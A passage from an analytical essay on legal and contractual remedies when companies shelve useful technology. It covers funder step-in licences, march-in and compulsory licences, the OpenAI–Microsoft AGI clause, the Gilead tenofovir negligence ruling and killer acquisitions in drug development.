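Both contracts send most disputes to private arbitration. Each side submits a proposed outcome, and the arbitrators must choose one of the two without changing it, which discourages extreme demands. Patients have no part in the proceedings, which are confidential, so they might never learn that the charity had tried to rescue a drug.

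### Global access terms

The Gates Foundation, which funds research on diseases of poor countries, often wants a company to keep its technology and sell it at a profit in rich countries. It therefore asks for a non-exclusive licence, limited to making products available where they are needed for its charitable work.

The foundation's 2022 contract with Vir Biotechnology shows how this works when the foundation buys shares. The foundation had invested $20 million in the Californian company in 2016 and agreed to invest about $40 million more, for work on HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. Vir promised to make the resulting products affordable in developing countries, at a price no higher than production cost plus a margin that is redacted in the public copy. The foundation can license the work to others if Vir says it is unwilling or unable to continue a project, fails to resume within a set time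 after notice, goes bankrupt or seriously breaches the contract.

The agreement expressly covers drug candidates that Vir has discontinued. A buyer of the technology must accept Vir's commitments in writing. If Vir seriously breaches the agreement and does not correct the breach, the foundation can also require Vir to buy back the foundation's shares or find another buyer for them. That gives Vir a financial reason to comply even when the licence itself would cost it little.

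For ordinary grants, the Gates Foundation has used a simpler clause, explained in its *Humanitarian License Frequently Asked Questions* (2018). The licence applies from the start, so nobody has to prove that the company has stopped. It covers the project's results and any earlier technology needed to use them, as long as the grantee has the right to license that technology. The table compares the four contracts.

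| Contract | What opens the licence | Time to respond | Exclusive | Handover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proteostasis Therapeutics | 180 days without reasonable efforts | 60 days | Yes | 60 days |
| Milken Institute template | An interruption | 30 days, then 90 to resume work | Yes | 90 days |
| Vir Biotechnology | Stopping, bankruptcy or serious breach | Redacted | No | Reasonable help, details redacted |
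| Gates Foundation standard clause | Nothing further | None | No | Promptly on request |

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds epidemic vaccines, calls its version the public health licence. Contracts collected by Law Insider give CEPI a worldwide, royalty-free licence to develop, make and sell the vaccine it funded, but only in events the contract lists. The MSF Access Campaign (2019), run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, objected that these events were too limited for the licence to be a robust safeguard.

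COVID-19 tested both funders' terms, although the problem then was scarcity rather than abandonment. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, found that CEPI's contract with the vaccine maker CureVac appeared to let CEPI demand, in some circumstances, that the company share its technology with other manufacturers, but too little of the contract was public for the group to establish the exact conditions. ImpactAlpha's *Linchpin of Gates Foundation’s health strategies* judged that the Gates Foundation's agreements had failed the test of the pandemic.

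CEPI has since reviewed its practice. The *Equitable Access Review of CEPI's COVID-19 Vaccine Development Agreements* (2022) suggested adding people from civil society and from poorer countries to the committee that advises on access. According to a later review published by CEPI (2025), newer agreements have transferred technology to manufacturers in several regions and secured CEPI's right to direct how vaccines are used in an emergency. Governments may follow CEPI's example, as the Pandemic Agreement that the World Health Assembly adopted in May 2025 includes an article on access terms in publicly funded research. DNDi's *Implementing Article 9.5 of the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (2026) examines that article.

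All these rights belong to the funder. A patient cannot invoke them, and a funder may hesitate to use them against a company whose cooperation it needs on its next project. It also has to find someone who can take over the work and pay for it.

### GSK's tuberculosis vaccine

Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, most of them in poor countries. The only licensed vaccine is about a century old and protects adults poorly. In 2018 the British drug company GSK and the non-profit Aeras reported promising results for a candidate vaccine, M72/AS01E. M72 is a protein based on the tuberculosis bacterium, and AS01E is an adjuvant, an ingredient that strengthens the immune response.

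The trial enrolled more than 3,500 adults in Kenya, South Africa and Zambia who had a dormant tuberculosis infection. After three years, 13 of the 1,626 vaccinated people in the main analysis had developed tuberculosis of the lungs, compared with 26 of the 1,663 who received a placebo. The estimated efficacy was about 50 percent, but with so few cases the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 2 to 74 percent, so regulators would need a much larger trial.

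GSK decided not to run one itself. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that the company had put its resources into more profitable vaccines, especially Shingrix, a shingles vaccine that uses the same family of adjuvants. Shingrix was earning more than £3 billion a year by then. GSK denied that it had reduced its commitment to global health, and has continued to help with the tuberculosis vaccine.

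In January 2020 GSK licensed its tuberculosis vaccine candidate, M72/AS01E, to the Gates Medical Research Institute, a non-profit that the Gates Foundation funds. The institute took charge of developing the vaccine for poorer countries with a heavy burden of tuberculosis, while GSK kept the commercial rights in rich ones. GSK also kept control of the adjuvant, AS01E, and agreed to supply it. The institute still depends on GSK for the adjuvant, because another one might not work as well with M72 and the institute would have to test the new combination from an early stage.

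The licence isn't public, so it's hard to judge what would happen if GSK ran short of adjuvant. The Medicines Patent Pool (2019) did publish the terms on which it licensed another tuberculosis product, the drug sutezolid, to the same institute. They require the institute to follow the Gates Foundation's global access policy and, if the drug wins approval, to help distribute it in the countries that need it.

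The Gates Foundation and the British charity Wellcome promised about $550 million for the large trial of M72/AS01E, which began in South Africa in March 2024. The trial started five and a half years after the first results, but more than four of those years came after GSK granted the licence. The institute had to raise the money and prepare trial sites, partly during the pandemic, so GSK's choice explains only some of the delay. By 2025 about 20,000 people had enrolled, and the institute expected results around 2028.

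No contract is known to have forced GSK to hand over the vaccine. It agreed because a wealthy foundation was willing to take on a project GSK didn't want to pay for, and because the company could keep the markets most likely to earn money.

### The ADA-SCID gene therapy

Babies with ADA-SCID lack an enzyme called adenosine deaminase and are born without a working immune system. Most die within two years without treatment. Doctors can transplant bone marrow from a matched donor or inject the missing enzyme, but many children have no matched sibling, and the injections are expensive and do not fully restore immunity.

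Donald Kohn of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and colleagues in London developed a gene therapy in which doctors remove the child's blood stem cells, use a modified virus to add a working copy of the gene, and return the cells. In 2021 they reported on 50 children, all of whom were alive after two to three years. The treatment had lasted in 48 of them.

By then Orchard Therapeutics, the London company that had licensed the rights to the therapy in 2016, had lost interest in it. California's public stem-cell agency had committed close to $20 million to the work. In May 2020 Orchard announced that it would cut its staff by about a quarter and spend less on the therapy so that it could concentrate on other inherited diseases, where it expected a better return. ADA-SCID affects fewer than 20 babies a year in the United States, so even a very high price would bring in little.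 Because of the cuts, children who might have joined a trial had to wait.

Orchard had licensed the invention from the universities, and by 2022 the rights were back with UCLA. University licences commonly set development milestones and let the university cancel if the company misses them. A company that has lost interest often has little reason to resist, because cancellation ends its licence fees.

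Kohn's team still included the people who had invented the therapy and treated the children, so UCLA recovered the know-how along with the patents. It later licensed the therapy to Rarity, a new company organised as a public benefit corporation. In 2025 the researchers reported on 62 children, followed for a median of seven and a half years. All had survived, and the therapy had worked in 59. The FDA had still not approved it, five years after Orchard pulled back.

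Returning the licence is the most complete remedy described so far, but it didn't fund manufacturing or an application to the regulator. Rarity has to raise that money to serve the same small group of patients that Orchard found unprofitable. As a public benefit corporation, Rarity may accept lower returns, but it still needs investors or grants.

### The Newport ventilators

The US government had no comparable inventor to turn to when a project for cheap ventilators collapsed. After studying the risk of a pandemic, health officials wanted a portable ventilator costing less than $3,000 for the national stockpile. Hospital ventilators typically cost about $10,000 at the time. In 2010 the officials gave a contract worth about $6 million to Newport Medical Instruments, a small Californian manufacturer. The government hoped to buy as many as 40,000 of the machines. Newport delivered three working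 prototypes in 2011.

Covidien, a large medical device company with ventilators of its own, bought Newport in 2012 for about $100 million. According to a *New York Times* investigation in 2020, it asked for more development money, received about $1.4 million, and also wanted a higher price for each machine. In 2014 it told officials that the project was not profitable enough and asked to leave the contract. The government agreed. (Whether Covidien bought Newport to stop a cheap rival is a question for competition law.)

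Medtronic, which bought Covidien in 2015, disputed that a usable ventilator had been lost. It said the prototype could not have met the government's requirements at the agreed price. Officials started again with Philips, on a contract of nearly $14 million, and the FDA cleared the new design in July 2019. The government ordered 10,000 machines, but none had arrived when COVID-19 reached American hospitals in early 2020.

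The government knew about the decision and could have objected, but it released Covidien from the contract. Suing would have been slow, and a reluctant manufacturer might have delivered a poor machine. A good step-in right would have let officials take the drawings, test results and prototypes to another company in 2014. This right would have worked better still if the sale of Newport had required officials' consent, because they could then have questioned Covidien about its plans before it owned the project.

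### March-in rights

The US government has step-in rights over many inventions it pays for. Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, universities and companies may own inventions they make with federal money. The funding agency receives a licence for the government's own use. It also has a march-in right, which is the power to make the owner license others, or to grant the licence itself if the owner refuses.

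An agency can march in on any of four grounds:

- The owner has not taken effective steps to put the invention to practical use, and is not expected to within a reasonable time.
- The owner is not reasonably meeting a health or safety need.
- The owner is not meeting requirements for public use set by federal regulations.
- An exclusive licensee has broken the rule that products for the US market must be made substantially in the United States, or the owner never obtained its agreement to that rule.

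The first ground, which seems written for shelved technology, also applies to some products already on the market, because the Act defines practical use to include making an invention's benefits available to the public "on reasonable terms". The NIH, the government's medical research agency, uses the same phrase in its model exclusive licence. Campaigners argue that an unaffordable price is not a reasonable term. Companies reply that Congress meant the terms of a licence, not the price of a drug.

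Anyone can ask an agency to march in, but the agency doesn't have to agree. No petition had succeeded by the end of 2025.

| Petition to the NIH | Complaint | Why the NIH refused |
|---|---|---|
| CellPro's cell-separation device, 1997 | A patent dispute could remove the device from hospitals | The device would stay available until a rival had approval |
| Norvir, an HIV drug, 2004 and 2012 | Abbott had raised the price about fivefold | Patients could get the drug, and prices were a matter for Congress |
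| Fabrazyme, for a rare enzyme disorder, 2010 | A contaminated factory had caused rationing | A new manufacturer would need years to win approval |
| Xtandi, a prostate cancer drug, 2021 | Americans paid several times the price abroad | The drug was widely available, and march-in would be slow |

Fabrazyme was the strongest case on need, since patients were receiving reduced doses. The NIH's answer shows that a patent licence can do little quickly, because another company would have had to build a process for making a complex protein and then prove to the FDA that its version was safe. Patent owners can also appeal to a federal court, and the agency must wait for the appeals to finish if it is acting under the first or third ground.

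Few petitions have concerned inventions that nobody was selling, partly because outsiders rarely hear about such inventions. Owners report to the agency on how they are using an invention, but the agency must keep those reports confidential. A patient group therefore has to find out some other way that a promising compound exists, that federal money paid for it, and that its owner has stopped work.

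In December 2023 the Biden administration published a draft framework that would have let agencies consider price when deciding whether to march in. It drew more than 50,000 comments. Universities and drug companies warned that investors would avoid any invention connected to federal money. They pointed to 1995, when the NIH dropped a requirement for reasonable prices from its research agreements because companies had been refusing to sign. Supporters answered that owners have no reason to behave better if nobody expects the government to use this power. The administration left office in January 2025 without adopting the framework.

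The next attempt came in August 2025, when Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote to tell Harvard University that his department was reviewing its federally funded patents and starting the march-in process. He accused Harvard of failing to meet its duties on disclosure and American manufacturing, and demanded a list of its patents within a month. Harvard, which was fighting the administration in court over research funding, called the action retaliation and said it was committed to complying with the Act.

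Lutnick's letter threatened a large group of patents at once, in the middle of a wider political dispute. It did not identify an abandoned treatment that another manufacturer was ready to make. When a power depends on an agency's discretion, the agency can leave it unused for decades despite requests from patients, and an administration can still use it to put pressure on a university.

### Compulsory licences

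Many countries can override a patent, regardless of who paid for the research, by granting a compulsory licence. This lets others use the invention without the owner's consent, in return for payment. Some countries grant one when the owner fails to "work" the patent, which means making the invention or otherwise supplying it there. Under the Paris Convention, the main treaty on the subject, applicants for such a licence must wait at least three years after the patent is granted, and they cannot get one if the owner has a legitimate reason for not working the patent. The United States has no general working requirement, but its government can use any patented invention for its own purposes if it pays compensation.

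In 2012, India granted a compulsory licence for the cancer drug Nexavar. The German patent owner, Bayer, charged about 280,000 rupees for a month's treatment, roughly $5,500 at the time. Natco, an Indian manufacturer, offered the same drug for 8,880 rupees, or about $175. Indian law allows a licence after three years if the owner does not meet the public's reasonable needs, charges an unaffordable price, or fails to work the patent in India. The patent office found against Bayer on all three points. Bayer had supplied only a small fraction of the patients who needed the drug, and it imported what it sold.

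Bayer argued that the price had to cover the cost of research, including research that failed, and that cheaper copies from another Indian company were already reaching patients. The patent office rejected the second argument because Bayer was suing to stop those copies. It ordered Natco to pay Bayer a royalty of 6 percent of sales, which an appeal board raised to 7 percent, and the higher courts left the licence in place.

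The remedy worked because Natco already knew how to make the drug. Nexavar is a small molecule that a capable chemist can copy from published information. A vaccine or gene therapy is much harder to copy because it depends on particular cells, equipment and procedures that the owner may keep secret. A patent has to explain the invention, but it doesn't have to include everything a manufacturer later learns about producing it reliably.

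The COVID-19 vaccines made this difference obvious. In October 2020 Moderna promised not to enforce its vaccine patents during the pandemic. But it didn't offer its manufacturing methods, so a programme in South Africa backed by the World Health Organization had to work them out from public sources. The scientists had a laboratory version of Moderna's vaccine by early 2022, but they were still a long way from factory production and approval. The data and materials that Proteostasis promised to deliver within 60 days could therefore be worth more than the patent licence.

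### OpenAI's contract with Microsoft and its promise to rivals

To take over an AI model, a company would need enough computers to run it and the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. Microsoft has had access to both for years through its contract with OpenAI. That contract once contained a condition meant to protect OpenAI's mission. Microsoft would lose its rights to the new technology if OpenAI created artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026).

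Originally OpenAI's board would have decided when the company had reached AGI. OpenAI and Microsoft changed this in October 2025, as part of the restructuring that gave the OpenAI Foundation its stake. Willison (2026), a software developer who traced the clause through successive announcements, quotes the new version, under which an independent panel of experts would check any declaration that OpenAI had reached AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel agreed or until 2030, whichever came first. According to Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026), Microsoft had already secured rights to other intellectual property until 2032.

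In February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI said that their contract's definition of AGI, and the process for determining whether it had been achieved, were unchanged. Two months later they removed both, so there is no longer a panel and OpenAI has no contractual duty to announce AGI. Under the new terms, announced on 27 April, Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 (Microsoft, 2026). OpenAI will share its revenue with Microsoft through 2030, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress" and up to a total cap.

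The companies changed their deal because of commercial pressure. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud service. Microsoft feared this would breach their contract and had reportedly considered suing. Altman and Nadella, the two chief executives, then negotiated for a few weeks. OpenAI became free to use other cloud companies, and Microsoft no longer had to worry that a declaration of AGI would cut it off.

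Microsoft could enforce its rights because it had a signed contract, a clear financial loss and the means to go to court. Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026) reports that Microsoft earned $10 billion from its commercial agreements with OpenAI in the three months to 30 September 2026, almost 11 percent of its revenue.

The licence also resembles a step-in right in that Microsoft might be able to keep selling a model if OpenAI stopped offering it, depending on terms that neither company has published. But OpenAI is winding down the transfer of its frontier research, except for what Microsoft needs to sell the products. Microsoft could therefore keep an existing model running without learning how to build the next one, much as a vaccine manufacturer might hold a patent without knowing the methods behind it. It would also do so only if that suited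 its business. Users have no rights under the contract, just as the public had none under the AGI clause.

That clause was still one of the few binding terms that limited who could profit from AGI. It would have kept AGI away from an ordinary for-profit company and left it with one that a charity controls. Its practical value is uncertain, because OpenAI depended on Microsoft's money and computers and might have bargained the right away at the last moment. In effect, OpenAI bargained it away earlier, and nobody outside the two companies is known to have had a vote.

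OpenAI's 2018 Charter expressed concern that developers racing to build AGI would neglect safety. The company promised that if another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

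This promise lacks almost everything that makes the Proteostasis contract enforceable. Nobody outside OpenAI decides whether a rival is close to AGI or sufficiently careful. The Charter sets no deadline for acting once the promise is triggered, and it does not list the weights, computers or staff that OpenAI would contribute. A rival probably couldn't sue, because it gave OpenAI nothing in return for the promise. California's agreement with OpenAI requires the company to keep the Charter public, which lets people see a breach but gives them no way to stop it.

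The promise is vague partly because OpenAI could not have known in 2018 who its rivals would be or what help they would need. A rigid commitment might have obliged it to strengthen a reckless competitor. It could still have named an independent body to decide when the promise applied, as its 2025 contract with Microsoft did for deciding whether AGI had been reached. Without one, the decision belongs to directors and executives, who would have to conclude that a competitor was both ahead of them and worthy of their help while their own company is preparing to sell shares to the public.

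## Liability for holding back a safer product

Patients can sue the company that makes their medicine for negligence if its carelessness injures them, even though they cannot use a funder's step-in rights and seldom have a contract with the company. About 24,000 people with HIV brought such a claim against Gilead Sciences, a Californian drug company. They alleged that Gilead had held back a safer version of the drug they were taking to protect its income. On 3 August 2026 the California Supreme Court ruled against them.

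### Two forms of one medicine

Both drugs deliver tenofovir, which stops HIV from multiplying. Tenofovir does not work when swallowed and can quickly damage the kidneys when injected, so Gilead developed prodrugs, compounds that release tenofovir inside the body after patients swallow them. The first was tenofovir disoproxil fumarate (TDF), which the FDA approved in October 2001. It became a mainstay of HIV treatment, but it could harm patients' kidneys and bones. Gilead was also studying tenofovir alafenamide fumarate (TAF), which is said to be more stable in the body and therefore to work at a lower dose.

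According to Justice Groban's (2026) majority opinion for the Supreme Court in *Gilead Tenofovir Cases*, Gilead then compared the drugs in a 14-day trial, giving TAF to 20 people and TDF to 10. In 2004 it stopped developing TAF, saying the two drugs did not seem different enough. It resumed work in 2010, ran its first large trial in 2013 and won approval in November 2015, two years before its patent on TDF expired.

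The patients say TAF could have been on sale in 2006. Their lawyers' brief, *Plaintiffs' Answering Brief on the Merits* (Graham, Kershaw, Jenner and colleagues, 2024), cites company documents that scheduled a 2006 launch and predicted that TAF would "cannibalize" TDF's sales. According to the brief, Gilead then decided to delay TAF until TDF's patent was about to expire, "regardless" of how safe and effective TAF was. The delay would let Gilead move patients to a newly patented drug before cheap copies of the old one arrived, a tactic that competition lawyers call product hopping.

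Gilead says it would have gone "all-in on TAF" if the small trial had shown a meaningful improvement, because a better drug would have attracted new patients and earned an extra $1 billion between 2008 and 2013. A drug that was only as good as TDF would have replaced TDF's sales without adding to them. Gilead says it returned to TAF because people with HIV were living longer, and ageing itself causes bone loss and weakens the kidneys.

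No jury has decided which account is true. Gilead has conceded that its 2013 trial gave substantial evidence that TAF was easier on kidneys and bones, but this concession doesn't show what the company knew in 2004.

### Suing without a defective product

People injured by a product normally have to prove that it was defective in its manufacture, design or warnings. California holds the makers of most products strictly liable for defective designs, so they must pay even if they were careful. In 1988, the state's Supreme Court exempted prescription drugs from this rule, fearing that companies would otherwise develop fewer of them. A patient who blames a drug's design must therefore also prove negligence.

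The Gilead patients did not try to prove that TDF was defective. Groban treats this as a concession that it was not, but the California Court of Appeal's *Gilead Tenofovir Cases* (2024) records that the patients denied conceding this. They had dropped the issue because they feared that federal law would override any claim that an FDA-approved drug was defective. They also did not want TDF withdrawn and accepted that some patients and doctors prefer it. They complained that Gilead had denied them the choice between the two drugs.

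The plaintiffs relied on section 1714 of California's Civil Code, which dates from 1872 and makes everyone responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care. In January 2024 the California Court of Appeal let this claim proceed. It held that if a company has invented a drug that it knows is safer than its existing one and at least as effective, it must take reasonable care to avoid harming the existing drug's users when it decides whether and when to sell the new one. For this part of the case, Gilead had not contested the allegations about its knowledge and motives, so the judges assumed they were true.

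Gilead called the proposed rule a "duty to innovate". The Court of Appeal rejected the label because the patients did not claim that Gilead had to invent anything, but it agreed that an endless duty to improve products would be unworkable. The court left Gilead free to argue later, with better evidence, that no duty should arise before a phase III trial, the large study that regulators normally require. It also dismissed the patients' other remaining claim, for fraudulent concealment, finding that Gilead had no duty to tell them about TAF.

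### The Supreme Court's reversal

Five of the seven justices joined the majority opinion: Groban, Corrigan, Liu, Kruger and Desautels, who normally sits on the Court of Appeal. Chief Justice Guerrero agreed only with the result, and Justice Evans dissented. The decision ended nearly 23,000 cases, according to *Gilead Sciences Secures Landmark California Supreme Court Victory* (2026), an announcement by Gilead's law firm, Orrick.

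Groban doubted that a manufacturer could be negligent towards users of a product without a defect, but he left that question open and assumed that Gilead owed its customers a general duty of care. He then asked whether decisions about developing a new drug should be exempt from it. California courts decide this using seven factors from *Rowland v. Christian*, a 1968 case about the duties of landowners. They apply the factors to a whole category of conduct, so Gilead's motives did not count at this stage.

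The most important factor is whether a company could foresee the harm. Groban held that it could not, because early trials are too small and short to show that one drug is safer than another. He cited FDA estimates that about a third of drugs in phase II trials move on to phase III, and that 25 to 30 percent of those do well enough to move past it. By those estimates, a drug entering phase II has an 8 to 10 percent chance of getting that far. But the estimates cover all kinds of drugs, and TAF's chances were probably better because it released the same active chemical as a drug the FDA had already approved.

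Groban also thought the link between delay and injury was too remote. TAF might have failed its large trials, the FDA might have rejected it, or a patient's doctor might have preferred TDF. The only factor he counted in the patients' favor was the certainty of harm, since they alleged physical injuries.

Groban noted that companies often have good reasons to delay a drug, such as the need to treat a more urgent disease that has no treatment. He wrote that delay purely for profit would be morally blameworthy only if a company could reliably know before the large trials that its new drug was safer.

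His remaining reasons were the cost of the duty and its effect on research. Gilead had estimated that finishing TAF's trials and bringing it to market would cost about $100 million, and the work took five years once it resumed. If a promising early result could lead to a lawsuit, companies might stop testing backup drugs, or delay a good drug until they had tested every alternative. They might also spend more on small improvements to old medicines and less on diseases without a treatment. Insurance against such claims could make medicines more expensive.

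Guerrero would have ended the case sooner. She thought that manufacturers in any industry are liable only for defective products, and that the majority had created needless uncertainty by assuming a wider duty. Kruger, joined by Corrigan and Desautels, wrote separately to stress that they accepted this assumption only for the sake of argument. These four of the seven justices said that existing precedent rules out a claim like this one without a defect, which is a bad sign for future plaintiffs even if their facts are stronger.

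### The case for letting a jury decide

Evans disagreed with Groban on nearly every factor. She began from the rule that everyone must take reasonable care. Gilead wanted an exemption from that rule, so in her view it had to show that public policy clearly supported one. Groban had stressed that no court had ever imposed this kind of liability, but Evans did not think the patients needed a precedent. Refusing the exemption would not by itself have made Gilead liable. She wrote that a company that had spent its money on a more pressing disease would almost certainly defeat such a claim.

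Evans wanted a jury to decide what Gilead had known. Juries already weigh disputed science in cases about asbestos, medical malpractice and defective drugs. She also questioned why a manufacturer would learn anything about its own drug from FDA approval, since the manufacturer supplies the data.

Much of Evans's argument depends on Gilead's exclusive rights. A driver whose carmaker doesn't offer automatic emergency braking can buy from another company. But Gilead controlled every tenofovir drug, and its patients needed one to stay alive, so they could not punish delay by switching to a competitor. Evans concluded that negligence law was one of the few protections they had. Groban replied that Congress grants patents to reward expensive research, and that courts would upset this bargain if they made companies hurry to replace their own patented drugs.

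Evans thought the burden on Gilead was small. According to the company's internal documents, winning approval for TAF would cost another $82 million. Gilead had more than $700 million in cash and marketable securities at the end of 2003, and its tenofovir drugs brought in $101.8 billion between 2001 and 2021. Evans called the predicted damage to research speculative. In 2017 the same court had dismissed a similar prediction from the drug company Novartis, when it held that the maker of a brand-name drug could be liable for inadequate warnings on generic copies. Evans also cited a study by the research organisation RAND, which found that drug litigation had substantial benefits and substantial costs but could not determine which were greater.

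The patients' lawyers had anticipated the argument about phase III trials. A company decides when to run such a trial, so if it has no duty until the trial is finished, it can avoid the duty by postponing the trial. Graham and colleagues add that Gilead admitted in the Court of Appeal that its main proposal would protect a company whose negligent delay caused thousands of deaths, even if profit was the only motive.

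Groban worried that the opposite rule would force companies to pay for a large trial whenever a small one looked promising, which would be a serious burden. But the patients asked only for reasonable care, and a company with weak early results or a better use for its money would have a defence. The harder problem is that the company might have to spend years in court proving that defence.

### The claims that remain

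If Gilead had completed TAF's trials in 2006, won approval and then kept the drug off the market for nine years, much of the majority's reasoning about scientific uncertainty would not apply. *California Supreme Court Rejects a "Duty to Innovate" for Drug Manufacturers*, an analysis by Gibson Dunn, which represented business groups supporting Gilead, also says the reasoning depends heavily on TAF being untested. But Groban ends with a broader rule that covers decisions about any "allegedly safer alternative drug", without mentioning approval. Evans thought the ruling might protect companies even after phase III trials. Later courts will have to decide which reading is right.

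The majority also left open whether makers of other products have such a duty. Groban mentioned carmakers that do not install the latest safety technology, and warned that the patients' theory could apply to many industries. The question would probably also be undecided for an AI company that kept selling a model with no defect while holding back a safer one.

Patients can still claim that a drug was negligently designed, and Groban suggests that they might use a better alternative design as evidence. They can also sue for fraud or under consumer protection law if a company misled the public. Neither route would have been easy for the Gilead patients. They had avoided design claims because they feared federal law would block them, and the Court of Appeal had ruled that Gilead could stay silent about TAF. A false public explanation for stopping work on a drug might be easier to challenge than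 silence, but patients would still have to show that the false explanation caused their injuries.

### Hindsight and internal documents

Once people know how something turned out, they tend to think it was predictable. A jury that knows TAF won approval might conclude too readily that Gilead should have expected approval in 2004. The majority's worry is strongest when a company had real scientific doubts, because jurors would have to imagine not knowing the outcome.

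The argument against liability is weaker when a company wrote down a purely commercial reason. For example, managers might have written in a memo at the time of the decision that the new drug looked safer but would take $500 million of sales from the old one, so the company should wait until the old patent expired. The memo would record what they believed before anyone knew the outcome, and it would show that scientific doubt was not why they stopped. Jurors could judge that reasoning without reconstructing years of research.

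The managers might have been too optimistic about the drug, and each patient would still have to prove that it would have arrived in time, that a doctor would have prescribed it and that it would have prevented the injury. A later trial may answer some of these questions, as Gilead's did. Groban would object that the company still could not have known at the time that the drug was safer. But a company can also be at fault for choosing not to find out, if it stops testing because it fears that a good result would hurt its sales.

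Courts could limit the duty to cases where documents from the time show that a company expected its new product to be safer and stopped for commercial reasons alone. That would remove much of the hindsight problem and leave most research decisions alone, but it would also encourage managers to keep commercial reasons out of their documents. Directors would have an opposing incentive to record those reasons, because the same documents could help them in a Delaware shareholder suit by showing that they had studied the decision and acted for the company's long-term value.

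Few cases would be as clear as the one with the imaginary memo. The patients say Gilead's documents show that it planned to protect TDF, while Gilead argues that it had no reason to wait because it expected $1 billion from a superior TAF. The majority's rule means that no jury will have to decide between these accounts.

### What damages could achieve

A win in the Supreme Court would only have let the patients try to prove their case at trial. The court agreed to review the case in May 2024 and heard argument two years later, according to *Gilead Tenofovir Cases*, a case summary by the law firm GMSR. By the time the court ruled, 22 years had passed since Gilead stopped work on TAF, and the drug had been on sale for more than ten years. Damages could have compensated people for their injuries, but they would have come too late to bring the drug to market sooner.

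The prospect of damages might still change a company's decision in advance, but damages that are uncertain and decades away may not be enough. Suppose that in 2006 Gilead had expected a 50 percent chance of having to pay 24,000 patients $100,000 each, or $2.4 billion in total, twenty years later. At a discount rate of 8 percent a year, the expected payment would have been equivalent to about $260 million in 2006. Graham and colleagues say the delay earned Gilead billions in additional profit after 2017. If the gain was $2 billion, received in 2018, it would have been worth about $790 million in 2006 at the same discount rate, so Gilead would still have done better by waiting. Larger awards or faster courts could reverse the result, but a company making the decision could not count on either.

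Damages would be even less effective when a company abandons a technology for good. Because Gilead eventually tested and sold TAF, the patients have strong evidence that it is safer. If Gilead had dropped TAF permanently, there might have been no large trial, and the patients might never have heard of the drug. A duty of this kind could therefore leave a company with less legal risk if it abandons a product than if it releases it late.

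The proposed duty would also protect only people injured by a product the company was already selling. It would not have covered the Argus II users, because they were not harmed by an older device that Second Sight sold in place of a safer one. Even patients who won would receive only money, and the company would keep the patents and knowledge that someone else would need to make the safer product.

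## Competition law and suppressed technology

Competition law, or antitrust law in the United States, usually allows a company to hold back its own invention, as Gilead may have done with its safer HIV drug. In 1908 the US Supreme Court even let a paper bag maker enforce a patent on a machine it had never used. The law is stricter when a company buys a rival's technology, agrees with rivals to hold technology back, or withdraws an old product to force customers onto a new one.

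Competition authorities can investigate the suppression of a technology more easily than patients or shareholders can. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice can demand internal documents and ask a court to block an acquisition. The European Commission can prohibit a merger without going to court, and can fine companies up to 10 percent of their yearly turnover for illegal agreements. Competitors and customers can also sue, and those who win in American courts receive triple damages.

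### Buying a rival to shut it down

In a killer acquisition, a company buys another to end a project that would compete with its own product. The newcomer in the earlier example, whose safer product would earn 250 after development costs, would be an obvious target. If the newcomer launched its product, the established company would lose its old product's profit of 100 a year, or 500 over five years. It could offer 400 for the newcomer, and both sides would gain. Once it owned the project, it would have to spend another 300 to add 50 to its profits, so it would end the project.

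*Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) tested whether drug companies buy competing projects and then shut them down. It followed more than 16,000 drug projects over about 25 years, including projects that changed owners. It counted an acquired project as overlapping if the buyer already had a drug or project that treated the same kind of disease through the same biological mechanism. If buyers kill competing projects, overlapping projects should stop more often than others after the purchase, but not before it.

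The data fit that prediction. After adjustments, 13.4 percent of overlapping projects showed some development activity in a given year, compared with 17.5 percent of acquired projects without an overlap. The two groups had not differed significantly before the purchase. The drop occurred mainly where the buyer had most to protect, in markets with few competing drugs and where its own patent had years left. Overlapping deals also clustered just below the value at which companies must notify the authorities.

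Cunningham and colleagues tested several innocent explanations. The result also held for companies with a single drug, so it wasn't just a matter of buyers keeping the best of several. Buyers didn't seem to be after the scientists or the technology either, since only 22 percent of the inventors went on to work for the buyer and there was no sign that buyers used the acquired technology in their later drugs. Buyers also didn't pay significantly less for overlapping companies, though they probably would have if those companies' projects were already failing.

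To estimate how common killer acquisitions are, they assumed that overlapping purchases are of two kinds. Development always stops after a killer acquisition, while after the others it continues as often as it does after purchases without an overlap. If n is the share of killer acquisitions among overlapping purchases, then 13.4% = n × 0 + (1 − n) × 17.5%, so n is 23.4 percent. Overlapping projects made up 22.7 percent of all acquired projects, so killer acquisitions were about 5.3 percent of the total, or 46 a year. If the other overlapping projects are instead assumed to continue as often as projects that nobody bought, the estimate rises to 7.4 percent, or 63 a year.

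This calculation attributes the whole gap between the two groups to deliberate killing, although some buyers may not have wanted to pay for two similar projects. Cunningham and colleagues consider their figures conservative, because some killed projects may have continued for a while. They are less sure about the overall effect on society. The prospect of a buyout by an established firm may lead founders to start more companies, but it may also lead them to develop near-copies of existing drugs.

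The European Commission hired the consultancy Lear to look for killer acquisitions. Lear assessed 6,315 deals from 2014 to 2018, including licences and research partnerships, according to Van Bael & Bellis' *New Study Recommends Increased Scrutiny of R&D Collaborations* (2024). In 240 of them, the deal put closely overlapping drug projects under one company's influence, and in 92 of those cases one of the projects later stopped. That 38 percent rate is weak evidence on its own that the deals led companies to stop projects, because most drugs in development fail anyway. MLex's *Killer acquisition concerns highlighted by EU study of pharma sector* (2024) reports that 89 deals, or 1.4 percent of those assessed, may have deserved scrutiny. The law firm Freshfields, in *The Dark Side of the Moon*, found no conclusive evidence of killer acquisitions in the study.

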